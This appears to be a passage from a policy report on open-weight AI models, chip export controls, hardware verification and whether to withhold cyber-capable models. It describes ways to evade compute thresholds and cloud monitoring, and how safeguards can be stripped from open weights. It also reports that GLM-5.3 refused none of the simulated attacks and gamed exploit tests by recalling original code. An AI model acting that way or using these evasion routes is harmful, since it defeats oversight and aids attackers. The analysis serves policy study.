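Serving many users is another matter, and DeepSeek's operating data give a rough idea of how many chips it takes. One Ascend 950DT wrote 7,409 tokens a second with V4.1 Flash. If that model is the same size as V4-Flash, K3 uses eight times as many parameters for each token, so the same card might write about 930 tokens a second with K3. Suppose a company wanted to run a million AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. It would need

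1,000,000 × 50 / 930 ≈ 54,000 cards

This is about as many chips as the training run used, and a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The calculation leaves out the chips that process prompts, so the real number would be higher. Sixteen cards could run at most about 300 such agents.

Chip controls can therefore stop a country from using K3 throughout its economy, which is the advantage Heim cares about most, but they cannot stop a small group from using it. Some harmful uses need very little computing power. Commey cites British government estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

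Most people who want to use a large model at scale will rent chips, so cloud companies are the best place to monitor large-scale use. According to Ansari, much of what this requires is available now. Billing records show which customers use which chips and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy in one study, though nobody has properly tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split the work among several providers, so that none sees all of it.

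### Why training thresholds miss strong models

Governments have mostly used thresholds on training compute to identify who is developing powerful models. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, while the diffusion rule and Beijing's October draft set theirs at 10^26. DeepSeek V4-Pro's training run was close to the lower threshold, and Kimi K3's, at an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, was less than a quarter of the higher one.

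The chip shortage may partly explain why K3's training run fell below 10^26 operations. At the speed Cunningham assumes for K3, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about seven months for a run that size. A threshold meant to identify the most capable models can miss Chinese ones partly because export controls have kept their training runs small. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which would exclude K3 there too.

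A lower compute threshold would not solve the problem, because much of a model's ability now comes from post-training. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training and writes that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. Inspecting the pre-training run would have given a regulator no warning of this.

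Ansari lists four ways to stay under a threshold:

- fine-tune an existing model
- distil a larger one
- enlarge a model after its first training run
- spend more computing power on inference instead of training

Open weights make the first of these available to everyone. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of pre-training. For K3, that would be at most 2.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, which a cluster of 760 H100s at 40% of its rated speed could do in a little over eight days. A developer who fine-tuned K3 would report only this small training run, although pre-training the model had taken a hundred times as much computation.

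Beijing's draft avoids some of these problems because it also uses a model's size and its rank among the world's models. Rank is closest to what a regulator cares about, but someone has to test the model to determine it, and for an open model that has to happen before publication. A compute threshold may still help regulators decide which laboratories to ask.

### Checks built into the chip

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose and by how close they are to use. Location checks are the most practical of the new ones. A server in a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d between them must satisfy

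d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip that was really in Singapore could answer much sooner. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem further away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware. But a location check does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia that worked for Alibaba would pass.

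Attestation is meant to fill that gap. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The H100 can do this too, but the versions Ansari reviewed cover only one chip at a time, and a large training run uses thousands. This is a serious problem for the proposal in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to let weights circulate freely and rely on attestation instead.

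Metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware. A stronger design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. Every circuit would need regular authorisation to keep its part of the chip working. Nobody has yet built a working prototype.

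All three mechanisms depend on the chip's designer and manufacturer. Washington can require these mechanisms as a condition of selling Nvidia's chips, but it has no such power over Ascend chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes. Ansari regards attacks on individual chips as a limited threat, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of them one by one. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is a more serious danger, because it affects every chip in a production run. China, the country under inspection, would control both stages for Ascend chips. It would have to agree to the checks, and probably also let foreign experts take chips apart to confirm that they work as described.

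Export controls therefore make verification somewhat harder. If China fills its data centres with Ascend chips, American officials lose the information they could have gained from checks on Nvidia chips. Satellite images can partly replace it, as the study of Horinger showed, but they reveal only how much power a site can draw, not what it is training. This is still a weak argument for selling China more chips, because Beijing kept most H200s out for eight months and would probably be no more willing to accept chips that report their location to Washington.

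Published weights could make it easier to check a proof of training, in which the developer saves the model at intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each version. Inspectors then repeat short stretches of the run to check that each version leads to the next. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can check whether they match the last fingerprint. Researchers have not yet made such proofs secure and efficient enough for a frontier run, and the proofs would not reveal a run that the developer never declared. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared runs by visiting data centres. Ansari considers such visits feasible today, but they need the host country's permission.

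### What evaluators found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is so far the best-studied example of an open model that could help attackers. Zhipu announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. However, people who run open weights themselves can remove such safeguards.

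On 17 September CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite that judgment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and add tests by their own company, Anthropic. They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders since April. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

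Anthropic sells closed models and gains if buyers think a free competitor is dangerous, but other evaluators also found a large improvement. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor. Zhipu had reported a similar gain. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but still far from reliably breaking into networks.

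Some of Irregular's scores probably exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 would find unknown flaws in real software. In the tests that produced them, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that remembers the original program can look for the line that has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that had been there from the start. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

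The evaluations also differ on how far behind GLM-5.3 is. Mythos Preview was less than five months old when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's broader index of cyber tests and finds a longer lag. This may be because GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at other cyber tasks.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides more practical evidence. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before the update reaches users. Lee used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have less time than before to deliver a fix to users after publishing it.

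None of these tests measures actual harm. By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, used this as an argument against banning open models, according to Blanco. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often discover a break-in late and may never learn which model the attackers used.

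### Whom withholding delays

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that wrote exploits almost as well. Commey's paper offers a way to think about whether withholding a model like this is worthwhile. It considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and three groups that want it:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals
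- opportunistic adversaries, who would use the model only if it were easy to get
- defenders, meaning the many organisations and volunteers that maintain software

If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. They might build one, steal one, distil a model or use a rival's release. The chance that a group has found a substitute by time t is

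1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so that its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

Publishing the model helps a group only to the extent that it would otherwise still be waiting. Its expected gain at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, defenders would have gained 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47 and sophisticated adversaries 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43. The defenders gain slightly more, even though the model is more useful to the adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Opportunistic adversaries have few other ways to get such a model, so they gain almost its full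 value. They are the strongest reason not to publish.

Commey then compares four policies by their total welfare,

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

where b is the benefit of access per year, H is the harm per year, ρ is the rate at which later years count for less, and I is a one-time cost for losses that last because nobody can recall the weights. The calculation uses a single set of illustrative values and then 2,048 other combinations.

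| Policy | Welfare with illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. More generally, in the model, publication becomes more attractive as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simpler version of the model, there can be a rate of substitution above which publication is better than control, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, control is better at every rate.

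Giving defenders early access works only if they put protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. For one typical defender, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's value for μ is 2.5. A head start of two weeks, as long as Zhipu held back its weights, would then succeed only 9% of the time. The four and a half months or so between Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights would give slightly better than even odds.

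A rival's release changes the answer. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a similar model takes nothing away from it. Publication with safeguards is then better than control if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

where Δb is the extra benefit of access per year, Δh is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, Δm is the extra opportunistic misuse and ΔI is the extra one-time cost. With Commey's illustrative values, Δb is 0.26, Δm is 0.21 and the right-hand side is 0.13. Publication is better if defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year, or 40% of the extra misuse.

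This applies better to a state that secretly built or stole its substitute than to a public release. When Zhipu publishes a model, defenders and opportunistic adversaries can download it on the same day. Withholding a comparable American model then prevents less misuse, but publishing it also adds less to defence. The main exception is a defender barred from using Chinese models, as a US federal agency would be under one of the proposed bans. Such a ban would slow defenders' access to substitutes but not adversaries' access, so it would be more important for American developers to offer defenders a model.

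In Commey's model, chip controls can affect the delay between downloading an AI model's weights and being able to use them. When Commey adds this delay to the illustrative case, immediate publication is better than a head start only if defenders can use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. A chip shortage could hold back some adversaries, but it would hardly affect a state with thousands of Ascend chips, and many defenders also lack suitable chips. Nobody has measured these delays or how quickly each group finds substitutes, so Commey's model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for choosing a policy.

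### The options left

Defences can improve even if nobody controls the model. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check such findings and send the most urgent to those who can fix them. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. A browser can update itself within days, but hospital equipment may go years without an update.

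Open models have trailed closed ones by roughly half a year on cyber tests, so the best closed model could also serve as an early warning of what anyone will be able to download about six months later. But this works only if evaluators get early access to closed models. If American laboratories keep their strongest models for internal use and do not let outsiders test them, a comparable Chinese model could appear with no public warning. Relying on the average lag can also be misleading, since even Zhipu did not expect GLM-5.3's cyber ability to improve so quickly.

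Governments could require cloud companies to verify their large customers and report suspicious use. This would make it harder to run tens of thousands of agents in secret, whatever model they used. It would do little to stop someone who owns two servers, or a customer who moves to a provider in a country without such rules. It would also give governments and cloud companies more information about lawful businesses, many of which chose open models partly for privacy.

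The most ambitious option is an agreement between the United States and China to test the strongest models before publication and hold back those that fail. It could start without new hardware, because a promise not to publish is much easier to monitor than a promise not to train. Beijing's draft licensing system would give Chinese officials a way to enforce it, and the two governments already have a dialogue on advanced AI. But they would have to agree on the tests, and Washington would have to apply them to American open models such as Ergo. Other countries could still publish. Inspectors would notice a violation only once the weights were public and could not be recalled. China would probably also want something in return, most obviously access to better chips, which supporters of export controls would be reluctant to offer.
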